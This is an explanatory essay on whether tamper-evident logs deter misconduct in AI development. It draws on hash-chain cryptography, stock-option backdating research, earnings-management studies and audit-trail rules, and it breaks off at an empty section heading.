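# Do tamper-evident records of AI development decisions change how developers behave?

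## What a tamper-evident decision record is and how it might change behaviour

A decision record states who decided what, when, why and on what evidence. It is tamper-evident if any later change to it can be detected. Some researchers want companies that build AI systems to keep such records of their training runs, their choice of tests and their decisions to release a model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log that links each version of a large language model to the approvals and waivers behind it. One purpose of the log is to let an investigator find out, after something goes wrong, who approved what. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future field experiments to test whether the log also changes what developers do beforehand.

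Suppose a team has to show, before release, that its model refuses dangerous requests. The company requires a score of at least 75 out of 100 on an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The score varies between runs because models answer with some randomness. The team runs the test five times, gets 71, 74, 69, 78 and 72, and puts the 78 in the release file. The 78 is a real score, but the average is 72.8, and a model with only a 30 percent chance of passing any one run has an 83 percent chance of passing at least one of five. The team might have acted differently if every run had gone into a log that it could not quietly edit. That depends partly on what such a log can prove, which is less than the name "tamper-evident" suggests.

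### Hashes, chains and trees

The basic design comes from Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They began with the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A computer file has no such pages and can be edited without visible signs, so they used a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. A hash is easy to compute, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. Finding two different files with the same hash would take more computing than is practical.

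In a hash chain, each entry's hash is computed from its text and the previous entry's hash: hₙ = H(textₙ, hₙ₋₁). Here is a log with three entries and invented four-character hashes. Real hashes are commonly 64 characters long.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 March: the pass mark is 75 | none | a41c |
| 2 | 3 March: run 1, score 71 | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | 4 March: the head of safety approves release | 7be0 | d25f |

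In April the model causes harm, and someone changes the 71 in entry 2 to 78 so that the approval looks proper. The hash of entry 2 is now, say, e913, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7be0, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. The forger can fix this by writing e913 into entry 3, but then entry 3's own hash is no longer d25f. Someone who controls the whole file can recompute all the hashes and produce a valid chain with a false history. Anyone else who has kept a copy of d25f can still detect the forgery, because the new hash won't match it.

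So a copy of the latest hash has to be kept outside the organisation. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested publishing it in newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep copies. The company Surety has run a chain on these principles since 1995, and in 2018 its current hash was still appearing in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Without an outside copy, even crude tampering can succeed. The log in *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for filtering what a screen-sharing AI assistant sees, is a plain hash chain. Its check catches altered or reordered entries but accepts an empty log, or one that has lost its most recent entries. In the table, for example, the first two entries would still form a valid chain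 if entry 3 were deleted.

For a more exact date, a time-stamping authority can sign the hash together with the time it arrived. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), adds such a stamp to each session. Because an authority might collude with its client, Haber and Stornetta proposed putting each client's hash into the next client's certificate, so that backdating a record would require inserting it into a series that other people already hold. They thought the only remaining fraud was to fabricate a series long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

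Checking a chain means going through its entries one by one, which is slow when the log is long. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until one hash, the root, remains. In a log of four entries, the proof that entry 3 is present, called an inclusion proof, needs only the hash of entry 4 and the joint hash of entries 1 and 2. Anyone with entry 3 can use these to recompute the root and compare it with the published one. A consistency proof takes an old root and a new one and shows that the new log still contains every old entry, unchanged and in the same position. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, could use 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a given event was present, where a plain chain might need 800 megabytes. The public logs of website certificates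 use Merkle trees, and *Right to History* (2026) takes those logs as the model for recording what AI agents do.

These proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the keeper of a log knows nobody will audit an entry, the keeper can tamper with it undetected, so the log is by definition not tamper-evident. A dishonest keeper can also show different histories to different readers, so readers have to compare the roots they receive.

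### What a seal leaves open

A seal cannot show that an entry was true. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious user can insert garbage, which the log will then preserve. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a prototype that issues signed receipts for automated decisions about AI requests. The receipts seal what the caller asserted, and Beshane notes that they do not verify which model was running, who the user was, or whether the timestamp supplied with the request was right.

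Dates have a similar weakness. A timestamp generally shows only that a text existed by a certain time, so Haber and Stornetta treat it only as evidence that nobody has backdated the document. If a team makes a decision in January but writes and timestamps its reasons in March, the reader will be misled even though the timestamp is correct.

A seal also can't show that the record includes every decision. Haber and Stornetta had a partial answer to this. A company that routinely stamps all its documents does so before anyone knows which ones will turn out to be incriminating, and it can't later alter them or destroy them unnoticed. Haber and Stornetta called such documents "tamper-unpredictable". The argument works for the forger in April but not for the team with five runs, which knows which scores are awkward as soon as they appear, before it has written anything down. In that case, the software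 that launches the test has to make the entry at launch, before the score exists. In Beshane's main test condition, saving each record to disk and signing it took about 16 milliseconds, which matters for a busy online service but not for a release decision.

The third gap is that a published hash can prove a team had a particular plan by a certain date, but not that it had no other plan. A team can fix its plan without revealing it by writing down how it will score a test, publishing the hash of that text, and releasing the text later, when anyone can check that the two match. The published hash is called a commitment. It conceals the text only if outsiders cannot guess it. Someone who suspects that the text is either "pass" or "fail" can hash both words and compare, so a careful author adds a long random string to the text before hashing it.

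Well before the 2014 football World Cup final, a Twitter account posted that Germany would win 1-0 in extra time and that Götze would score, supposedly as proof that the sport's governing body was corrupt. *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (Lumley, 2014) explains that someone could do this by setting up several accounts, posting a few dozen plausible predictions on each, and deleting the ones that fail. Hashes make this easier, because the failed predictions never have to appear in readable form. A person can post hashes of two contradictory messages and reveal only one, a loophole that *Staking Claims with Scheduled Tweets* (2020) mentions in passing. With four yes-or-no predictions, sixteen hashes cover every combination, so one of them is bound to be right.

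The evaluation team could do the same. It could seal five plans on Monday, each with a different way of scoring the answers, then look at the results on Friday and reveal only the plan under which the model passes. The hash would match and the date would be genuine, even though the team chose that plan after seeing the results.

The remedy is to count the commitments. If every commitment has to go into one append-only log (a log that accepts new entries but exposes any removal or rewriting of old ones) under the team's name, a reader who sees five commitments and only one opened text can treat the other four as failures until the team opens them. AsPredicted, a website where researchers file study plans before they collect data, does something close to this. Simonsohn (2024), who helped design such platforms, explains in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre-registrations Critique* that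 the site flags plans that are too similar. It also bundles plans for similar studies filed within days of each other, so that each one links to the rest. *Bitcoin as a Platform*, a set of lecture slides, describes a harsher method, in which the author puts down a deposit and loses it if they don't open the commitment before a deadline. None of these measures helps if the team can file under several names, as Lumley's hypothetical fraudster did.

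### When a record deters

Suppose the log is reasonably complete. In the standard economic account of deterrence, a developer who cuts a corner gains G and faces a penalty F with probability p, so cutting the corner is worthwhile only if G > p × F. If the penalty is ten times the gain, cutting the corner is worthwhile only if p is below 0.1.

For a log, p is a product:

p = (share of such acts that the log records) × (share of those entries that someone reads with care) × (share of those readings on which someone acts)

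If the log records 90 percent of cut corners, someone reads 10 percent of the relevant entries, and half of those readings have consequences, then the probability p that a cut corner is penalised is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. With a penalty ten times the gain, the expected penalty is 0.45 times the gain, so a team that weighs only these two amounts keeps cutting corners. If the share of entries read rises to 60 percent, p becomes 0.27 and the expected penalty is 2.7 times the gain. The expected penalty equals the gain when about 22 percent of entries are read. Perfect recording, with the share read still at 10 percent, would raise p only from 0.045 to 0.05.

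Cryptography mainly affects the first factor, by keeping an entry from disappearing after someone has made it. On these numbers, making a log harder to tamper with should change behaviour very little if few people read it. It could do more because a record that nobody can clean up remains a risk to developers for years, and an accident, a lawsuit or a new regulator may bring readers they never expected, which raises the second factor. It is hard to guess how much weight developers give to that prospect. The figures here are made up, and people respond to the chance of detection they believe in, which may be far from the true one.

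The model also includes only two options for the team, cutting this corner in this way or following the rule. People under observation can also move the unwanted conduct to a place that the log does not reach, which is called displacement. The evaluation team could run the test informally before the logged phase begins, adjust the AI model until the result looks good, and then log one clean run. It could run the test once, as the rule requires, but choose an easier test. It could write an entry so vague, such as "results support release", that no later reader can show that it was wrong. Or it could settle the matter in a conversation, or on a machine that the logging software does not cover.

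A change of method has a well-known precedent in business. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services before receiving them, which harmed the firm as a whole.

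Displacement reduces the same product that deterrence depends on. With 60 percent of entries read and half of those readings acted on, deterrence fails if the recorded share drops below a third. Vague wording lowers only the share acted on. With 90 percent recorded and 60 percent of entries read, deterrence fails if that share drops below about 19 percent. Closer reading could therefore deter some teams and lead others to keep decisions out of the log, and we cannot tell from the arithmetic which effect is larger. Displacement is also hard to measure, because all four kinds make the log look cleaner. A fall in logged violations is weak evidence of better conduct without some measure of conduct from outside the log.

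### Answering for a decision before and after it

Deterrence depends on people knowing that they are cutting a corner, but often they don't fully realise it. A team can sincerely believe, for example, that its fourth run was the first in which the setup worked. The relevant evidence for such cases comes from psychology, where accountability means the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen, 2017, following Lerner and Tetlock).

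Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed an already large literature and found that this expectation can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse, depending on the circumstances. Among the studies that Tetlock and Mellers collect, some found that accountable people gave better-calibrated probabilities and took contrary evidence more seriously. Others found that they grew defensive and kept putting money into failing projects. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The kind that does requires people to expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and to feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

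Someone who knows what the audience wants can supply it, and someone who has already taken a position will put their effort into defending it. Only a person in neither situation has much reason to look for objections. An entry that the team writes before the first run, for a reader whose preferences it cannot guess, comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, while one written after the release for a manager who wanted the release meets neither. The seal may do some harm here, since the author may feel bound to defend a prediction that nobody can erase. That last point is extrapolation, because the experiments concern accountability in general, not sealed logs.

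What people are held accountable for also matters. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence analysts, distinguish judging people on how rigorously they reached a conclusion (process accountability) from judging them on whether the conclusion was right (outcome accountability). Judging by outcomes punishes people for bad luck and invites the kind of manipulation seen at Heinz; an analyst could inflate an accuracy score by taking on more easy questions. Judging by process can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous to their superiors. Tetlock and Mellers recommend combining the two in a mixture that depends on the task.

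A decision record is mostly a tool for process accountability. It holds reasons, evidence and signatures, all of which can be in order even when the model is unsafe. Holding a team accountable for outcomes is harder, because the harm from a bad release may come late, be hard to trace, or by luck never happen. One partial fix is to include a forecast in the entry that can be checked later, such as the number of serious incidents the team expects in the first six months.

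## Executive stock options and the two-day reporting rule

In August 2002 the United States began requiring executives to report new stock options within two business days. Before then, they could sometimes wait a year or more. Researchers could use share prices to measure how companies responded, without relying on the companies' own records. A report filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, involves no hash, but it resembles a published hash in one respect, because an outside body holds a dated copy that the company can't quietly change.

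### Why a low price pays

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy the company's shares later at a fixed price, called the exercise price. Companies usually set it equal to the market price on the day of the grant, so the option pays only if the shares rise. A lower market price on that day therefore makes the option worth more.

*Stock Options* (Bickley and Shorter, 2008), a report for the US Congress, gives a hypothetical example. On 31 December 1998, a company's shares trade at $50, and its chief executive receives options on 10,000 of them. The paperwork gives the grant date as 15 August, when the shares were at the year's low of $30. Two years later, when the shares trade at $75, the chief executive pays $300,000 for shares worth $750,000, a gain of $450,000. If the options had been dated honestly, the gain would have been $250,000. The extra $200,000 comes at the expense of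 the other shareholders.

The company could have openly set the exercise price at $30, but it would then have had to record the $20 discount as an expense. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company expensed only the gap between the market price and the exercise price on the grant date, so an option granted at the market price appeared to cost nothing. An open discount could also have reduced the company's tax deduction. Tax law limited deductions for a top executive's pay above $1 million unless the pay depended on performance, and part of a discounted option's value did not. By falsifying the grant date, the company could give the executive the discount while keeping it out of the accounts.

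Backdating also required a reporting delay long enough to look back and choose a date when the share price was low. Heron and Lie explain in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (2006) that executives could often report a grant on a form that was not due until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. A grant made early in the year could therefore go unreported for more than twelve months. They cite a sample of grants from 1992 to 2002 in which the average delay was 170 days. According to a 2003 SEC complaint, the person who ran the option plan at Peregrine Systems, a software company, looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings and chose the day with the lowest share price as the grant date. The SEC alleged that Peregrine had understated its expenses by about $90 million as a result.

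### Two days of hindsight

The two-day deadline took effect on 29 August 2002 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The SEC publishes each report the day after it arrives.

Such a report, like a timestamp, shows only that the grant existed by the filing date, so a company can still claim that it made the grant earlier. But if the claimed date can be at most two business days before the filing, there is little to gain from backdating. Suppose a share price moves up or down at random by about 3 percent a day. On average, the lowest closing price of the past 120 trading days, roughly the average filing delay before the rule, will be about 20 percent below today's price. The lowest of the past 20 days will be about 9 percent below it, and the lowest of the past two days only about 2 percent. For a company that files on time, most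 of the profit from backdating disappears even if nobody investigates the date.

Researchers had known since the 1990s that share prices tended to rise after executives were granted stock options. Later studies found that prices also tended to fall before the grant, so a chart of the average price is V-shaped. Choosing the grant date in hindsight would produce this pattern, but so would foresight, if executives arranged grants just before good news or published bad news shortly before a grant. Lie argued in 2005 that foresight was an unlikely explanation, because the V shape appeared even in the part of the returns that came from the whole market, which executives would have had to predict. The new deadline allowed a better test because it limited hindsight to two days without limiting foresight.

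Heron and Lie collected 3,735 grants to chief executives between the start of the rule and November 2004. They left out grants that looked scheduled (those dated within a day of the anniversary of an earlier grant), since a company that fixes the date in advance can't choose it afterwards. For each grant they calculated the abnormal return, which is the share's return minus the return a statistical model predicts from wider market movements.

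For large companies, the results can be compared with 1,647 grants made between January 2000 and the rule. Under the old deadline, the abnormal return averaged −5.61 percent over the 30 trading days up to the grant and +3.67 percent over the 30 days after it. Under the two-day deadline, the figures were −1.03 and +0.99 percent. The difference was proportionally larger close to the grant. Returns under the old deadline were roughly six times as large in the week before the grant and roughly five times as large in the week after.

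Heron and Lie had no data on smaller companies from before the rule, so they couldn't measure how much it changed there. After the rule, these companies' shares still rose by 3.85 percent in the 30 days following a grant, about as much as large companies' shares had risen before the rule. The rule may have reduced a much larger rise or had almost no effect.

The second test compares grants made under the new rule by how quickly the executive reported them.

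| Report filed after the grant date | Grants | Abnormal return, 30 days up to the grant | Abnormal return, 30 days after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within one trading day | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| Two trading days | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| Three trading days | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than three trading days | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

The returns in the first row are statistically indistinguishable from zero. If executives had mostly been using foresight, prompt reporting should not have affected the V. The second row also suggests hindsight, because the largest daily movements fall on the grant date (−0.42 percent) and the day after (+0.69 percent), as expected if executives had two days of hindsight.

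The last row probably mixes cause and effect, because a company that decides on a grant on 30 March, dates it 1 March and files on 30 March will appear in the data as a late filer. Heron and Lie found that 21 percent of the grants missed the deadline. The rule had therefore made longer backdating visible, since anyone could compare the two dates and see that something was wrong. The SEC did very little about late filings. A company had to mention them in its annual statement to shareholders, but according to a lawyer whom Heron and Lie quote, the agency had not sued anyone for late filing alone since 2001.

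### How often companies manipulated the date

Average returns can't show whether there were a few large manipulations or many small ones. *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* (Heron and Lie, 2009) therefore estimated how common manipulation was, using 39,888 grants made by 7,774 companies between 1996 and 2005.

For each grant they took the share's return over the 20 trading days after the grant date and subtracted its return over the 20 days before. If the date was honest, the result should be negative about half the time. They assumed that it is always positive for a manipulated grant, because the whole point is to choose a low. If p is the share of manipulated grants and q is the share of negative results, then:

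q = 0.5 × (1 − p)

p = 1 − 2q

Suppose 385 of 1,000 grants have a negative result. Those 385 must be half of the honest grants, so 770 are honest and 230 are manipulated. The formula gives the same answer, 1 − 2 × 0.385 = 0.23.

The estimate can be too low or too high. The method misses manipulated grants that have a negative result, which may happen if the company looked back over a different period. When Heron and Lie used a two-day window for grants filed on the second day, their estimate rose from 9.9 to 11.8 percent. The method also counts grants that companies simply made after a fall in the share price or just before good news, which would make the estimate too high. Companies could hardly have backdated grants filed within one day but could still have used foresight, so these grants provide a check on the second error. The estimate for them was 0.3 percent.

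Companies had both motive and opportunity to manipulate unscheduled grants priced at the market. An estimated 23.0 percent of these grants were manipulated before the rule and 10.0 percent after it. Of the grants made after the rule, an estimated 7.0 percent of those filed on time were manipulated, compared with 19.9 percent of those filed late. Late filings made up less than a quarter of the grants after the rule but, on these figures, nearly half of the manipulated ones. The share filed on time rose from 66 percent in the last months of 2002 to 87 percent in 2005.

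In the deterrence model given earlier, the two-day rule seems to have worked mostly by reducing G, the gain from cutting a corner. This fits another of Heron and Lie's results. They estimated that, before the rule, companies with volatile share prices had manipulated 29.0 percent of these grants, compared with 13.6 percent for companies with stable prices. G is larger when prices are volatile because there are deeper lows to choose from.

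The chance of a penalty remained small. Heron and Lie estimate that 29.2 percent of the companies, or about 2,270, manipulated at least one grant to a top executive during the decade. By the start of 2008, according to Bickley and Shorter, about 200 companies had come under federal investigation, corrected their accounts, or both, so most companies that backdated were probably never investigated. The SEC had sued seven companies and 26 former executives. A few people did pay heavily. The former head of the health insurer UnitedHealth agreed to give back about $419 million in options and other benefits, on top of roughly $200 million already surrendered, without admitting or denying wrongdoing.

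### The effect of the Enron scandal

When the rule took effect, executives had other reasons to be careful. Enron and WorldCom had collapsed, investors were suspicious, and prosecutors were looking for fraud. Companies might have stopped backdating in late 2002 even under the old deadline.

Heron and Lie accept that scrutiny may have contributed, but they point out that it can't easily explain why the results differed by filing delay. All the companies in the table operated under the same scrutiny, yet the V disappeared only where reports were prompt. That argument is good but incomplete, because companies chose when to file. A careful company may both report quickly and date its grants honestly, and might have done the same without the rule.

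Their second study includes a regression on 18,899 grants, with a separate term for each year. The gap between the returns after and before a grant was 5.0 percentage points smaller under the new rule if the executive filed on the second day. Late filing added back 4.4 of those points. Since 2002 is the only year with grants under both deadlines, the 5.0 points come essentially from comparing grants made before and after 29 August of that year. That difference is much harder to attribute to Enron, which had already filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

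The same regression gives the rival explanation some support. Apart from the effect of the rule, the gap was 4.3 points smaller for 2002 grants than for 2001 grants, so part of the decline seems to have come before the deadline changed. Part of that difference could be noise, since the regression uses ordinary returns and the stock market was volatile in 2002. In the smaller set of 8,614 grants for which Heron and Lie could identify the auditor, the estimated effect of the rule falls to 3.7 points and is no longer statistically significant.

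Fear of a backdating investigation is a poor explanation, because the press made backdating a national scandal only in 2006, after nearly all of these grants. General scrutiny most likely had some effect, and the deadline a larger one. The filing pattern is the best evidence for the deadline's effect, especially the absence of a V in stock prices around grants that executives reported within a day.

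### Real dates and managed news

After the scandal, many companies began to fix their grant dates in advance, which seemed to solve the problem completely. Bickley and Shorter listed mandatory scheduling among the options for Congress, and Heron and Lie had estimated that companies manipulated only 0.9 percent of the grants that fell on the anniversary of an earlier one.

A grant date set in advance creates a different opportunity. A chief executive who expects options on 1 March gains if the share price is low that day, and has some control over what investors hear in February. The company can publish a cautious forecast before the grant and hold back news of a large contract until afterwards. In *Right on Schedule* (2018), Daines, McQueen and Schonlau again found a V-shaped pattern, with negative abnormal returns before scheduled grants and positive ones after them. Measures of the chief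 executive's incentives and ability to influence the share price explained these returns. They also documented several ways of lowering the price, including changing what companies disclosed and when.

This is displacement to another method, and the filings do not show it because the grant date is real, the exercise price matches the market and the report is filed on time. The harm may even spread further than before. Backdating moved money from shareholders in general to the executive, but an artificially low price in February also hurts anyone who sells that month.

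It is less clear how much of this behaviour was new. Aboody and Kasznik studied 2,039 apparently scheduled grants from 1992 to 1996, found that share prices rose by almost 2 percent afterwards, and concluded that executives were timing the news. But they counted a grant as scheduled if it fell within a week of the anniversary of the previous year's grant, so some grants could have been backdated. When Lie narrowed the window to one day, the pattern disappeared. Heron and Lie also found little price movement around scheduled grants up to 2004. The V-shaped price pattern that Daines, McQueen and Schonlau report therefore seems to have grown as scheduling spread, although these studies cover different companies and periods.

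More recent grants show a similar pattern. According to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, Tim Hubbard and colleagues collected company news releases and examined option grants from 2009 to 2013. They found that share prices before the grants were significantly lower than expected, and that chief executives gained between $143,500 and $839,000, depending on the assumptions.

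These amounts are not trivial, but they don't show how much of the old profit executives recovered. That would require the same measure for comparable grants before and after the change. The closest available figure comes from the large companies in Heron and Lie's first study, where the rise in the 30 days after an unscheduled grant fell from 3.67 to 0.99 percent. About 27 percent of the old rise remained, including any effect of continued backdating, so on that measure managed news could have replaced at most about a quarter of the old gain at those companies by the end of 2004. The figure does not cover scheduled grants, which became common later and are where managing the news makes the most sense.

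Executives can also change the timing of the grant rather than the news. A company that knows it will soon announce good results can award options first, a practice known as spring-loading. BCLP's *SEC Tightens Accounting for “Spring-Loaded” Equity Awards* (2021) gives the example of Kodak, which made large grants to executives in July 2020, the day before a major announcement. Here too a prompt and accurate report doesn't help much, because it contains the date of the decision but not what the directors knew when they made it.

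In November 2021, SEC staff tried to make companies account for this unpublished information. Under their guidance, a company has to consider how the information will affect its share price when it calculates the cost of the options (Ho, *New SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin Covers 'Spring-Loaded Awards'*). The guidance covers how companies recognize and disclose that cost (Posner, 2021, *SEC Issues SAB No. 120 Regarding "Spring-Loaded" Awards*), but it does not prohibit the grants.

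Wolf, writing for the Center On Executive Compensation, has since advised companies whose financial year follows the calendar to make grants at least two business days after they announce their results. If a grant includes options for top executives, Wolf recommends that it also come at least five business days before the annual report, which is just outside the window in which the SEC requires extra disclosure of such options. The grant date alone doesn't show whether a company followed this advice to let investors absorb the news first, which is fair to shareholders, or to avoid the disclosure.

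## Company ledgers and audit working papers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set the two-day deadline for reporting option grants, also made it riskier for managers to manipulate their companies' profits. Accounting researchers still disagree about whether managers stopped or switched to methods that are harder to detect.

### Two ways to raise a profit

Suppose a company has promised investors a profit of $100 million and is heading for $94 million. Its customers owe it $200 million. It normally assumes that they will fail to pay 6 percent of this, and deducts $12 million from its profit. If it now assumes 3 percent, the deduction falls to $6 million and the profit reaches $100 million, although the company has received no extra cash. Changing an estimate to reach a profit target in this way is called accrual-based earnings management. Accruals are the items that make a company's profit differ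 from the cash it took in, and many of them, like the allowance for unpaid bills, depend on an estimate. The gain is usually temporary, because if customers do fail to pay 6 percent, the other $6 million will come out of a later year's profit.

The company could also reach its target by changing what it does, which is called real earnings management. Cancelling $6 million of research would be enough, because companies generally deduct research spending from that year's profit. Overproduction is a less obvious method. Suppose the company's factory has fixed costs of $30 million a year and makes one million units, all of which are sold. Each unit carries $30 of fixed cost. If the factory makes 1.25 million units and the company still sells one million, each unit carries only $24. The units sold then account for $24 million of the fixed costs, and the other $6 million stays in the books as part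 of the value of unsold stock. Profit rises by $6 million, even though the company has spent more cash and may never sell the extra units.

An auditor can ask for evidence when a company lowers the share of bills it expects to go unpaid from 6 to 3 percent. If the company cancels a research project to meet an earnings target, every entry in its books is still true, and managers are free to cancel projects. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007) cites an earlier survey in which 80 percent of participants said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet such a target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if this slightly reduced the company's value.

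### Did managers switch after 2002?

Cohen and colleagues looked for both kinds of manipulation in the accounts of 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005. Published accounts don't show manipulation directly, so the researchers estimated each company's normal figures. For each industry and year, they used a regression to predict accruals from the change in sales and the amount of property and equipment. They treated the gap between actual and predicted accruals as the part managers had chosen. They did the same for production costs, cash flow and discretionary spending (research, advertising and general overheads), predicting normal levels from sales.

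These gaps also reflect honest differences between companies. When Cohen and colleagues checked 12 companies with very large accrual gaps, more than half had big write-downs or restructuring charges. But the measure seems to capture some manipulation, since all but one of the companies in the accounting scandals of 2000 and 2001 had gaps in the top tenth.

Accrual manipulation, measured this way, grew from 1987, peaked in 2000 and 2001, and fell after the act. Most of the fall came from accruals that had raised profits. Meanwhile, production costs became abnormally high and discretionary spending abnormally low, as they would if companies were overproducing and cutting budgets. Some companies had an obvious motive to manipulate earnings, such as those that had only just avoided a loss or had met or beaten analysts' forecasts by no more than a cent per share. These companies also used accruals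 less, and real methods more, than companies in the same position before the act.

Two of the results fit the idea of a switch less well. The combined measure of all three real methods was already above its trend in 2000 and 2001, before the act passed. Companies that only just met their targets also scored lower on real manipulation than other companies, both before and after the act. If the measure captures what managers do to reach a target, these companies should have scored higher.

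Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, re-examined the study and supported many of its conclusions, but their attempt to replicate the original results had mixed success. They found that the two trends depended on some choices of research design, and that companies' tendency to substitute one method for the other was weaker after the act.

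A later study, *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* (Espahbodi, Espahbodi, John and colleagues, 2021), covered 1996 to 2018 and found no such switch. Real manipulation fell after the new regulations and stayed lower, while accrual manipulation fell at first but later returned to its old level. Much of the disagreement with earlier research comes from five variables the study added to its regressions to reduce measurement error. Without those variables, its data also show a rise in real manipulation.

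One of the five added variables is the previous year's value of the measure being predicted. Including it makes sense if a company always spends little on advertising because of its business. But if a company manipulates its spending every year, last year's manipulation predicts this year's, and the regression treats both as normal. Espahbodi and colleagues acknowledge that the added variables overcorrect in such cases. The accounts alone can't show which situation is more common, so the switch to real methods remains plausible but unproven.

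The return of accrual manipulation may matter more for judging a new system of records. Espahbodi and colleagues cite related work by Kedia and others, who found that companies stopped copying one another's poor accounting practices from 2003 to 2005 but started again from 2006 to 2008, possibly because the act's deterrent effect had faded. Someone assessing the act after three years would have overestimated its lasting effect.

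None of these studies isolates the effect of better records, because the act changed far more than record-keeping. *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior* (Wilson, 2006) mentions greater legal liability for executives, more independent auditors and greater public awareness of aggressive accounting. Executives also had to certify their companies' accounts and could lose incentive pay if the accounts broke the rules. Cohen and colleagues don't credit even the act as a whole with the fall in accrual manipulation, because investors, auditors and regulators had become more watchful after the scandals.

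### India's edit log

India has a rule that covers only record-keeping. For financial years beginning on or after 1 April 2023, a company that keeps its books in accounting software must use software that records every transaction and logs every later change with its date. The software must not let anyone switch the log off. *Audit Trail*, a March 2026 article in the journal of India's institute of chartered accountants, explains that managers can still change or delete entries, but the log must show that they did. The company must keep the log for at least eight years. The fine for breaking the rule is 50,000 to 500,000 rupees, which is very little for a large company.

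The rule also requires the auditor to report each year whether the software had a log, whether it ran all year for all transactions, whether anyone tampered with it and whether the company preserved it. Auditors usually disregard errors too small to matter to investors, but no such threshold applies here. The auditor doesn't have to give an opinion on why the company changed particular entries, but may use the log to look for suspicious ones.

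Spreadsheets fall outside the rule, even when the company uses them to calculate figures for its books. The finance team in the earlier example could try 6, 5, 4 and 3 percent in a spreadsheet until one gave the profit they wanted, and then enter the $6 million deduction in the accounting software. The log would show a single entry with no changes. The AI evaluation team used the same gap to report one good run out of five. The log would also do nothing about cancelled research or overproduction, since the books would record both correctly.

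Large companies have had trouble producing even the log the rule requires. KPMG's *Trends in audit trail reporting* (2025) covers 93 of India's 100 largest listed companies. In the financial year ending in March 2025, auditors reported at least one problem at 55 of them (59 percent). Seven of the 55 had problems only with preserving the log. The rest had the gaps below, and 31 companies had more than one.

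| Gap in the log | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| No log of changes by privileged users | 32 |
| No log at the level of the database | 31 |
| No report from an outside service provider, or one that did not cover the log | 12 |
| No log in the application, or for certain fields | 9 |
| Other problems, such as a log that was missing or did not work | 16 |

Privileged users, such as system administrators, have wider powers to change data than ordinary staff. Someone who edits the database directly bypasses the accounting program and any log it keeps. At about a third of these companies, then, the log did not cover changes by some of the people best placed to alter the books unnoticed.

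The existence of these gaps doesn't mean anyone used them. KPMG attributes them largely to the companies' dependence on software suppliers, because closing a gap may require upgrading or replacing a whole system. Among the 92 companies with reports for both years, the number with problems fell only from 55 to 54. Auditors found no material weakness in the financial controls of any of the 55 companies with problems in the latest year, and none of the gaps was purely a matter of tampering. The absence of tampering is only mildly reassuring, though, because unlogged changes by an administrator leave auditors little to find.

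KPMG counted gaps in the logs, but no study seems to have measured whether the rule has made Indian accounts more accurate. Such a study would be difficult because the rule applied to all companies from the same date, leaving no obvious comparison group. Researchers could compare companies with complete and incomplete logs, but companies with better software probably differ in other ways too.

### Closing the audit file

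Auditors also keep records of their own work, known as working papers. These resemble decision records more closely than a ledger does, because they show who tested what, when, on what evidence and with what conclusion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, sets the rules for them. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the papers to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and concluded. The team must also keep evidence that contradicts its final conclusion, and record any disagreements about important matters and how it resolved them.

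Auditors must finish their work and their reviews before they release their report on the company's accounts. They then have 14 days to assemble the final file. After that they may not delete anything from it, and each addition must carry a date, the name of the person who prepared it and a reason. The audit firm must keep the file for seven years. Under these rules the file is an append-only log, but the standard does not require a hash or an outside copy that would expose a change.

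The PCAOB shortened the deadline from 45 days partly to leave less time for improper alterations and partly so that its inspectors could start sooner, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024). The largest audit firms had to comply first, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and the others followed a year later. Many smaller firms will therefore first work to the new deadline in early 2027, when they finish auditing the 2026 accounts, so it is too early to measure the effect.

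A shorter deadline leaves less opportunity for hindsight, as the two-day reporting rule did for option grants. But a closed audit file, unlike an option grant report, stays with the audit firm, so someone there who can bypass the firm's software could still change it months later.

### Changing the clock at Deloitte Canada

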